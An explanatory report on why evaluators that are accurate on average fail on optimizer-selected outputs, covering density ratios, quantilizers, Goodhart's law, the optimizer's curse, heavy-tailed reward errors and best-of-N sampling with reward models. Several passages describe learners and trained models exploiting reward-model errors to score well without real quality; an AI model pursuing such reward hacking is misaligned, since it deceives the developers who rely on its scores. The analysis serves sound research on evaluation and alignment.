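# Why an evaluator that is accurate on average can fail on the outputs an optimizer selects

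## Average error and the error on selected outputs

An output's true value is how good it really is, such as whether a program does its job or a molecule binds to a protein. People use evaluators to score or accept outputs because the true value is slow, expensive or impossible to observe, so a score is only an estimate of it. For example, a test suite evaluates programs, a scoring formula evaluates molecules by their predicted binding strength, and a reward model, which developers usually train on human comparisons, evaluates a language model's answers.

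An optimizer is any procedure that uses the scores to decide which outputs to return. It may sort a list and keep the top entries, search through millions of possibilities, or train a model until its outputs score well.

Developers normally measure an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary examples that no optimizer has worked on. These examples come from the base distribution, and the evaluator's expected error on them is its average error. The system's user, however, receives the outputs that the optimizer returns, and the evaluator's expected error on those is the selected error. For the same evaluator, the selected error can be much larger or much smaller than the average error.

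### A thousand answers

Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 answers, 500 good and 500 bad, from 0 to 100 and labels those scoring above 50 "good". It mislabels 50 of the 1,000, so it is 95 percent accurate. An optimizer then keeps the 50 answers with the highest scores.

Suppose first that the 50 mistakes are all false positives, which are bad answers that the evaluator scores as good. Suppose also that each of them scores 99 or more and no good answer scores above 98. The optimizer then keeps exactly these 50, so the average error is 5 percent but the error on the selected answers is 100 percent.

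Now suppose the evaluator judges every bad answer correctly, and its 50 mistakes are good answers that it scores near 0. The other 450 good answers fill the top of the ranking, and the optimizer keeps 50 of them. This evaluator is also 95 percent accurate, but its selected error is zero.

The evaluator wrongly rejects 50 good answers, but the optimizer still has 450 others to choose from. If the pile had only 50 good answers and the evaluator rated all of them too low to be selected, the optimizer would return 50 bad answers, each correctly rated as poor. The selected error would still be zero, but the result would be useless, because selected error measures only how wrong the scores of the returned answers are, not whether those answers are good.

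If the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to its scores, about 2.5 of the 50 kept answers will be wrong on average, the same 5 percent as in the full set. A more accurate evaluator can do worse than a less accurate one. An evaluator that makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers is 99 percent accurate, but if all 10 are bad answers scored at the very top, a fifth of the 50 answers the optimizer keeps will be wrong.

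### The density ratio

Some notation makes the example general. Write P(y) for the probability of an output y under the base distribution, Q(y) for its probability after selection, and e(y) for the size of the evaluator's error on y, which is never negative. For verdicts of right or wrong, e(y) is 1 where the evaluator is mistaken and 0 elsewhere. The density ratio

w(y) = Q(y) / P(y)

is the number of times more likely selection has made that output. Each kept answer in the example goes from a chance of 1 in 1,000 to a chance of 1 in 50, so w is 20 for the kept answers and 0 for the rest. Since Q(y) = P(y) × w(y),

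selected error = Σ Q(y) e(y) = Σ P(y) w(y) e(y) = base average of w × e.

This holds as long as every output that selection can return has a nonzero probability under the base distribution. Statisticians use the same identity for importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution with draws from another. In the first case above, w × e is 20 for 50 answers and 0 for the other 950, so the average is 1,000/1,000, or 100 percent. In the second case, w is 0 wherever e is 1, so the average is 0 percent.

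The base average of w is always 1, so the identity also has the form

selected error = average error + covariance of w and e.

The error on selected outputs depends on the evaluator's average error and on whether selection favours the outputs that the evaluator gets wrong. A single average from a test on ordinary examples can't be used to determine whether selection favours those outputs.

Two upper limits follow. If W is the largest value that w takes, then putting W in place of w can only raise the sum:

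selected error ≤ W × average error.

Jessica Taylor used this limit to design a restrained optimizer, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution instead of taking the single best option. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, says that picking from the top 10 percent does at most 10 times as much harm on average as picking from the whole base distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent does at most 100 times as much.

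The other limit comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

selected error ≤ √(base average of w² × base average of e²).

This limit requires the average *squared* error, which a few very large mistakes raise more than they raise the average error. For right-or-wrong verdicts the two averages are equal, because each error is 0 or 1 and squaring changes neither. The table below applies both limits to the evaluator with 50 mistakes in 1,000.

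| Answers kept | w on kept answers | Most of them that can be wrong | W × average error | Cauchy–Schwarz limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| 500 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 200 | 5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 500% | 224% |

If an evaluator misjudges 50 of 1,000 answers, an optimizer that keeps 500 cannot fill its selection with those mistakes, however they are distributed, but one that keeps 50 can. At that point, which is a density ratio of 20, the average error no longer limits the share of wrong answers in the selection. For an evaluator that is 99 percent accurate, this happens at a density ratio of 100, and at 99.9 percent accuracy it happens at 1,000. Taking the best-scored of 1,000 random draws already permits a density ratio of nearly 1,000. The post *when to use quantilization* describes the worst case as an adversary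 who may place the whole loss on a single action if a strategy gives that action much more weight than the base distribution does.

In the table, the cruder first limit is better wherever either limit is informative, because w takes a single value on everything the optimizer keeps. Cauchy–Schwarz is more useful when w is very large on a tiny fraction of outputs and near 1 elsewhere. Suppose selection raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and barely changes the others. The largest w is 1,000, so the first limit allows a thousandfold increase in error. The base average of w² is only about 2, so the second limit allows a selected error of at most 1.4 times the square root of the average squared error.

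Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, base their theory of answer selection for language models on these quantities. They measure a reward model by its average squared error on responses drawn from the model without selection. They use "coverage" for the average density ratio over the selected responses, which equals the base average of w². They also prove a lower bound with the same square-root form. For any selection method, and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest attainable, there is some combination of true values and reward model on which the method falls short of a better distribution of responses by at least a quarter of √(C × average squared error). This bound describes the worst combination, and Huang and colleagues note that average squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their limits may be pessimistic for a given reward model.

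Equality holds in Cauchy–Schwarz only when w is proportional to the error. *DARC* (2026), a paper on risk-averse text generation, derives the equality condition for a version of the inequality that uses deviations from the mean. The first evaluator in the thousand-answer example meets both conditions, since w is 20 on every mistake and 0 on everything else, but few real evaluators will meet them exactly.

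Both limits use the size of each error and ignore its sign. If errors are averaged with their signs, an overestimate of 1,000 points on one output and an underestimate of 1,000 on an equally likely one average to zero, but an optimizer that selects the first output still incurs the full overestimate. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves more generally that when the hidden part of the true value can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the base distribution exactly carries a guarantee. Carey also covers the outputs that the identity leaves out, which have zero probability under the base distribution. If a strategy gives any chance to such an output, its possible loss is unlimited, because an error there adds nothing to the measured average.

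The same paper includes a small test of how well such guarantees predict results in practice. Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and full optimizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. On all three, the full optimizer scored highly but did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better. Quantilizers did not consistently beat plain imitation, however. The most selective quantilizer clearly beat it on a hopping robot task, for which the theory offered no guarantee, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a pinball game, for which the theory did offer one. The guarantees rule out some disasters but are poor predictors of how a particular selection will turn out.

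### KL divergence

The largest w and the base average of w² both measure how much selection changes the probabilities of outputs. Work on language models often uses a third measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the natural logarithm of w over the selected outputs. It is zero when selection changes nothing. Keeping 50 answers out of 1,000 gives a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0, and each further tenfold increase in selectivity adds about 2.3.

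The KL divergence indicates roughly how much ordinary test data is needed to estimate the selected error. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting an accurate estimate takes roughly exp(KL) draws from the base distribution. For the thousand answers that is about 20, the size at which a random sample contains one of the kept answers on average. At a KL divergence of 10 it is about 22,000, and at 20 about 485 million. At those divergences, a developer who tested an evaluator on a few thousand ordinary examples has next to no evidence about the outputs the optimizer selects. The rule is approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the 2015 paper's full theorem is more precise than the threshold in its abstract and includes a term for how much the logarithm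 of w varies around its average.

KL divergence does not limit the selected error by itself. The relevant inequality, which *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019) credits to Donsker and Varadhan among others, is in the present notation

λ × selected error ≤ KL + ln(base average of exp(λ × e)), for any λ > 0.

The last term depends on the evaluator, and its exponential gives very large weight to rare, large errors. In the earlier example, selection raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the evaluator is wrong by a million points about that output and right about everything else, its average error is 1 point before selection and 1,000 points on selected outputs, with a KL divergence of about 0.006.

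Even for right-or-wrong verdicts, selections with equal KL divergence can have quite different error rates. Keeping 200 of the 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.61, and at most a quarter of the verdicts on them can be wrong. A selection that spreads 73 percent of its probability evenly over the 50 mistakes, and the remaining 27 percent evenly over the 950 correct judgments, has the same KL divergence but an error rate of 73 percent. A reported KL value is therefore a fair measure of how much selection has taken place but weak evidence that the selection was safe.

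### Three ways in which selection finds errors

None of this explains why w and e should rise together. The most useful research on that question concerns Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these breakdowns into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

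In the regressional kind, selecting for high scores also selects for random errors that raise the score. The earlier post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which the score is the sum of the true value and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An output with a score of 4 then has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest kind, because the highest-scored output is still the best choice available and stronger selection still brings better outputs, though the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest.

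How much the evaluator's error undermines selection depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error, that is, on how often extreme values occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results for several families of distributions. When true value has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score mostly reflects extreme true value, and optimization remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier than that of true value, strong selection first becomes useless and can then become harmful, with true value falling as the score rises.

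In the extremal kind, selection reaches outputs unlike those on which the evaluator was tested. Manheim and Garrabrant give the examples of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, and a simple curve fitted to a range where the higher-order terms happened to be small. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a numerical example. The score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely, and the true value equals the score except at 1,000, where it is 0. The evaluator is right on 1,000 of the 1,001 outputs, and its average error is just under 1 point. An optimizer that picks the highest score always returns the one exception, with an error of 1,000 points. The density ratio is 1,001, so the error on the selected output equals the first of the two limits above. Averaging would not reduce this error, because the scores contain no noise.

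Neither mechanism needs anyone to intend the result. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator and the strength of the search against it as a separate setting, which matches the split between e and w. The same paper interprets the literature as showing that the gap widens as the search gets stronger. This is too strong as a general rule, because harder selection finds no mistakes in the case of the evaluator whose mistakes are good answers ranked at the bottom.

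The adversarial kind comes from an opponent or a learner that aims at the errors. For example, a programmer paid by the line of code can write a script that produces thousands of lines that do nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effects" for cases in which the party that sets the measure also gives others a reason to pursue it. The term comes from the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A model trained to score well is in the same position, because its training makes the score its goal. Such cases often overlap with the causal kind, in which somebody acts on the measure directly and breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Even if an evaluator's mistakes were harmlessly scattered when its developers tested it, a learner rewarded for each mistake it finds will produce more of the outputs that the evaluator misjudges,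 so the covariance between w and e grows with training.

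## Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

A company can afford one of ten projects. Its analysts estimate the value of each, and the company picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its possible errors average out to zero, the estimate for the chosen project will be too high on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

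Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. In it, A is the project the company picks and B is the project with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, because the company picked A, and A's true value is no higher than B's. The overestimate on A is therefore at least as large as the overestimate on B. B is the same project whatever errors the analysts make, so the error on B averages zero, and the overestimate on A must average zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever the errors can change which project has the highest estimate.

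Smith and Winkler's first example has three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate is the largest of three random errors, which averages 0.85. The table gives the average highest estimate for other numbers of options.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in standard deviations of the error |
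|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Equal true values are the worst case, because the choice then depends only on the errors. If the true values of the three options lie 1 standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. With gaps of 2 standard deviations, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which corrects a mistake in the original simulation that had made the overestimates look much smaller, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

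Errors that the options share do less damage. If analysts misjudge the amount of oil in a field, their estimates for every plan to develop it will be off in the same direction, so the mistake gives no plan an advantage. Smith and Winkler therefore expect positive correlation between the errors to reduce the overestimate, and negative correlation to increase it.

The winner's curse in auctions is a similar problem. When several oil companies bid for the same drilling rights, each relying on its own estimate of the oil in the ground, the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and to pay too much. Three engineers at Atlantic Richfield described the problem in 1971 to explain the poor returns on offshore leases. In an auction many bidders estimate one item, while in Smith and Winkler's problem one decision maker estimates many options, but in both the highest estimate is the most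 likely to contain a large upward error. Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than they think the item is worth.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is the inflated estimate, and that the decision itself can still be good. If the company has no other information about its ten projects and its estimates are all equally noisy, the project with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

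### Unequal noise

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to a very bad decision when some estimates are noisier than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives an example with ten options, each with an unbiased estimate of its value. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100.

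Yudkowsky says only that a bad option is likely to win. The probability is about 90 percent (this report's calculation). The highest estimate among the five good options averages $12.30. A bad option's estimate stays below that if its error is less than $32.30, or 0.323 standard deviations, which happens 62.7 percent of the time. All five bad options stay below with probability 0.627⁵, or just under 10 percent. By the same calculation, the winning estimate averages about $99, and the winner's true value averages about minus $17. Someone who ignored the five options with noisy estimates and picked any other would get $10 every time.

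In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a milder version with charities. The true effects of 30 programmes varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 lives for 15 "speculative" ones. Both groups were equally good on average. In 93 percent of 10,000 runs, the highest estimate belonged to a speculative programme, and most of the time this was the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the programme with the highest estimate.

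### Shrinking the estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value and to combine it with a prior, which is what the decision maker would expect of such an option before seeing the estimate. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean,

α = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²],

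where each spread is a standard deviation. In titotal's simulation α is 0.8 for a grounded programme and 0.2 for a speculative one. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for the first and 50 for the second. After the correction the simulated decision maker chose a grounded programme 90 percent of the time and was right 75 percent of the time.

The corrected estimate is the average true value of all the options that would have produced the same evidence. Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate uses only that evidence, so the choice gives no further reason to expect disappointment. When options are equally noisy and have the same prior, the correction lowers their estimates without changing their order. In Yudkowsky's example, it changes the order completely. If all ten options have a prior mean of minus $5 and a spread of $15, the actual mean and spread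 of their true values, then α is 0.98 for the good options and 0.02 for the bad ones. A bad option would then typically need an estimate of more than $750 to win, which is nearly eight standard deviations above its true value.

A more general correction, Tweedie's formula, works for any prior as long as the errors are normal with a known spread. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on optimizing the prompts of language models, gives it as

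corrected estimate = y + s² × (slope of ln f at y),

where y is the estimate, s the standard deviation of its error, and f the distribution of all the estimates. In the upper tail f is falling, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers high estimates.

In practice, nobody directly observes the spread of true values or of errors. titotal also notes that a decision maker who ignores correlations between errors will overcorrect. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of such difficulties, though it does discount some doubtful evidence, for example by multiplying the reported benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13.

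A good correction also does not guarantee better choices over a series of decisions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, the system scored them on a small set of test questions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. By the end of a run, the score on the test questions exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

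Keeping only apparent improvements adds to the overestimate. Hu and Tang consider a rewrite that is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The system accepts it only when the error is large enough to make the rewrite look better. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the rewrite appears better by about half a standard deviation. Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. However, an acceptance rule based on the Bayesian correction did not beat the simple rule over whole runs.

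Fresh data remove the bias when the errors are random measurement noise. They may not when the errors come from a predictive model, because a second model trained on new data can make the same mistakes as the first. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct examples in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on historical data, the data come from a randomized trial, and separate samples are used to choose and evaluate the policy. The reported gain can still be arbitrarily far above the real one. Their examples rely on small biases, such as those that arise when a fitting method pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce. These biases have little effect on accuracy on the historical data but can become large on the cases that the new policy favours.

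Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using artificial data in which no assignment could produce higher employment than random assignment. A standard method still estimated gains of around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent found in published studies of the real problem. This does not show that the published gains were false. They report that one of the research teams has since developed estimates that do not depend on such a model, to establish the gains rigorously.

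### Normal errors

An option can be excellent even when its estimate is clearly inflated. Suppose that score and true value are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, and that each is measured in standard deviations from its mean. An output with a score of z then has an expected true value of 0.95z. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has a score of 2.51 and a true value of 2.38. Choosing with a perfect evaluator would give an average true value of 2.51, so choosing with the imperfect one gives 95 percent of the possible gain over a random choice.

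Selection achieves the same percentage of the attainable gain whether it picks the best of ten or the best of a million, because the number of options changes the achieved and attainable gains by the same factor. Selecting with a much worse evaluator, with a correlation of 0.5, still achieves half the attainable gain.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this result can hold even when the error depends on the true value. If the two are jointly normal and true values vary more than errors do, the expected true value keeps rising with the score. Nearly all outputs with very high scores are good, but among them the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero, so the score barely helps to choose between them.

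### Light and heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas explain why in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). They model the score as the sum of the true value V and an independent error X, and optimization as keeping only the outputs that score above some threshold. Whether the kept outputs have high true value then depends on which combinations of V and X most often produce a high score.

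Suppose an output's true value V and the evaluator's error X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their sum, the score, is 10. The probability density of a pair (V, X) is proportional to exp(−(V² + X²)/2). This expression equals exp(−25) when V and X are both 5, but only exp(−50) when one is 10 and the other is 0. A high score therefore nearly always comes from a good output with a fairly large positive error, because one very extreme value is much rarer than two fairly extreme ones.

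Now suppose that the densities of V and X fall only as exp(−√x). For a score of 100, an even split gives exp(−14.1), while a score that comes entirely from one of them gives exp(−10), which is about 60 times as likely. A high score therefore comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X. If X has the heavier tail, it is almost always X, and the true value of the selected outputs falls back to that of an ordinary output. The boundary between the two patterns is a tail that falls as exp(−x), and statisticians call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than any such exponential.

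The table compares two evaluators under this kind of selection (author's calculation). True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first evaluator makes a normally distributed error on every output, and its score has a correlation of 0.95 with true value. The second makes no error on 999 outputs in 1,000. On the remaining one, it overestimates by at least 1, and by more than x with probability 1/x².

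| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, rare heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.2 |

The second evaluator has an average error of 0.002, against 0.26 for the first. It is slightly better than the first under mild selection but nearly useless under strong selection. It gives only about one output in 22,000 a score above 5, so a test on a few thousand ordinary outputs would probably include none of the scores at which it fails.

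Kwa and Thomas state the general conditions in terms of limits. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, repeat them with proofs:

- The expected true value returns to the average of the base distribution as the threshold rises if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is nearly always responsible for it.
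- The expected true value rises without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and an error above t + 1 becomes vanishingly rare compared with an error above t as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition.

The paper calls the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the name because the result is no worse than not optimizing at all. That is correct when the errors are independent, although the search effort is wasted and anyone who relied on the score will be disappointed.

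### KL penalties and the tails of real reward models

Developers commonly penalize KL divergence when they train a language model against a reward model, but this penalty does not prevent this outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the base distribution have a heavy tail, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base arbitrarily close to zero.

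Their construction moves a tiny amount of probability to outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x². Then one in a trillion outputs has a reward above a million, and the average reward among those outputs is 2 million. Raising their share to one in 100,000 increases the overall average reward by 20, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

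If the huge rewards are due to error and true value has a light tail, such a small change can't noticeably raise average true value. The trained model then gets a very high reward but is only about as good as it was before training. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper bound, the best model under the penalty can reach any level of true value when the penalty is weak enough.

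The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which may let true value grow too. They are more worried about training that holds divergence at a fixed level. A model that already gets a large reward from a few extreme errors can then gain more by making those errors more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere.

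To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's rewards for random token sequences looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's rewards for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous.

Since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for sequences with high Starling rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model would almost never have produced it. A model that returned this sequence 1 percent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, despite a large KL divergence of 13.35.

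This is moderate evidence for light tails in these two models. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the tests measured only the tail of the reward, so the tail of the error had to be inferred. Developers can also force a light tail by capping the reward, but a cap distorts the goal if true value is heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

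### Errors that depend on true value

Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, and they suspect that this dependence explains why other researchers had seen quality decline when they optimized against reward models. In their simple counterexample, true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is exactly right about outputs more than 1 standard deviation from the mean, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre outputs in between. Its errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. But a score of 10 almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It should approach 1, because the best of the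 mediocre outputs need the least error to reach a given score. Their conclusion still holds, because stronger selection never raises the expected true value above 1.

In a review published with the 2023 post, the reviewer considers independence implausible in most situations that matter, because of the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. The reviewer's example is smiling faces, which normally indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of artificial faces.

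Dependence between the error and true value can also make the selected output worse than an ordinary one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form. True value is never negative and has a light, exponential tail, while the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where true value is smallest. As the score rises, expected true value falls to zero, its minimum. It falls faster here when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, because a large error of a given size is then stronger evidence of a low true value.

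## Picking the best of N answers with a reward model

A company that chooses among ten projects has a fixed list of options, but a language model can write as many answers to a question as its operator will pay for. Best-of-N sampling uses this ability in three steps:

1. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, each independently of the others.
2. A reward model scores every answer.
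3. The system returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

The method needs no further training, and N is its only setting. A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include an excellent answer, but also more likely to include a bad one that the reward model greatly overrates.

### How strongly best-of-N can favour an answer

Best-of-N can return an answer y only if at least one of the N draws produces it. Each draw produces y with probability P(y), so the chance of returning y is at most N × P(y), and the density ratio w(y) is at most N.

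The exact ratio depends on the answer's rank. Let u be the share of the base distribution that scores below a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and it can be any one of the N draws. If no two answers tie, then

w = N × u^(N−1).

*Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on when best-of-N starts to do harm, uses this formula to show how quickly selection concentrates on the top scores. At N = 64, the ratio is 64 for the highest-scoring answer, 34 at the 99th percentile and 2.5 at the 95th. About 47 percent of the returned answers come from the top 1 percent of the base distribution.

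KL divergence grows much more slowly than N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that it is at most ln N − 1 + 1/N. This bound is 5.9 for a thousand draws and 12.8 for a million.

### A reward model that overrates 5 percent of answers

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are good. The reward model gives its top scores to 5 percent of all answers, every one of them bad, and it ranks the remaining 95 percent correctly. Best-of-N returns one of these overrated answers whenever the N draws include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.95^N. It returns a good answer if no draw is overrated and at least one is good, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.45^N.

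The table compares these probabilities with the two limits on selected error from the start of the report. The Cauchy–Schwarz column uses the base average of w², which for best-of-N without ties is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2.

| N | Returns an overrated answer | Returns a good answer | N × average error | Cauchy–Schwarz limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 5% | 22% |
| 4 | 19% | 77% | 20% | 34% |
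| 10 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% | 100% | 72% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 500% | 159% |

The first few draws help because they make it much more likely that at least one candidate is good. After four draws, a good candidate is very likely, and further draws mostly increase the chance of including an answer that the reward model overrates. By N = 100, the system almost never returns a good answer, although the reward model is as accurate on ordinary answers as it was at N = 1.

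The limit of N times the average error reaches 100 percent at N = 20 and gives no information from there on. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit stays below 100 percent up to N = 39. Both limits overstate the worst case, which is the example itself. Because w rises with the score, mistakes do the most damage when they are all at the top of the ranking, so an evaluator with a 5 percent error rate misjudges at most a fraction 1 − 0.95^N of returned answers. For any small error rate, this worst case reaches about 63 percent when N equals one divided by the error rate. For a reward model that is 99.9 percent accurate, that happens at N = 1,000.

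Mistakes at the bottom of the ranking do almost no harm. If the misjudged 5 percent are good answers ranked last, as in the second case of the thousand-answer example, best-of-10 returns a good answer 99.7 percent of the time.

### Squared error and coverage

Real reward models give graded scores and make errors of many sizes. Huang and colleagues analyse best-of-N in this more general setting, one prompt at a time. They measure its regret, which is the average true value of a comparator's answers minus that of best-of-N's answers. The comparator is some better way of producing answers, such as one that always returns a correct answer.

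Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers from the base model, C the comparator's coverage (its average density ratio), and R the largest possible true value or score. Once N is somewhat larger than C, the regret is at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²).

The term that falls with N accounts for drawing too few answers. If the comparator mostly returns answers that are rare under the base model, best-of-N needs many draws to find one as good. The term that grows with N accounts for the error from relying on the reward model, and follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz limit. The density ratio averages 1 and never exceeds N, so the base average of its square is at most N, and the selected error is at most √(N × ε²).

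Doubling N halves the part of the limit on regret that comes from drawing too few answers and raises the part that comes from the reward model's errors by 41 percent. Ignoring R and logarithmic factors, the best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the limit on regret at that N is proportional to (C × ε²)^(1/3). If ε becomes 1,000 times smaller, the best N becomes 100 times larger and the limit becomes 100 times smaller. The smallest regret that any method can guarantee is proportional to √(C × ε²), so the same change in ε makes it 1,000 times smaller. Even with the best N, best-of-N can therefore have much higher regret than the best possible method.

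Huang and colleagues prove that this shortfall can occur and does not merely reflect a loose upper limit. For any sufficiently large N, they construct a base model, a reward model and a set of true values for which the regret is at least about √(N × ε²), even though the comparator's coverage stays small. This regret comes from misjudged answers so rare that they turn up only when N is large. They also show that for every N, some case has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3).

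These are worst cases. When scores and true values are jointly normal, more draws always help, as the previous section showed. Best-of-N also comes close to the best possible guarantee when answers are either right or wrong. If a model answers a question correctly a fifth of the time, a comparator that returns only correct answers makes each of them five times as likely, so its coverage and its largest density ratio are both 5. The chance of drawing no correct answer shrinks exponentially with N. A few dozen draws will almost always include a correct answer, and with so few draws the reward model's errors can do little damage.

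Huang and colleagues tested this theory on several sets of questions, including GSM8K, which contains elementary school maths problems. They generated 20,000 answers per problem and resampled from them to simulate best-of-N. When they used OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, to pick the answers, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N increased, while the average score kept rising.

Using the OASST reward model to pick one of 8,192 answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini gave accuracy 5.6 percent lower than generating a single answer. With three larger reward models, of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the same procedure raised accuracy by 4.1, 12.1 and 13.1 percent. The comparison does not show whether a smaller N would have done better.

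### Ranking errors and win rates

Average squared error is a slightly odd measure for best-of-N, because multiplying every score by ten increases the error without changing which answer wins. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead uses measures that depend only on rankings.

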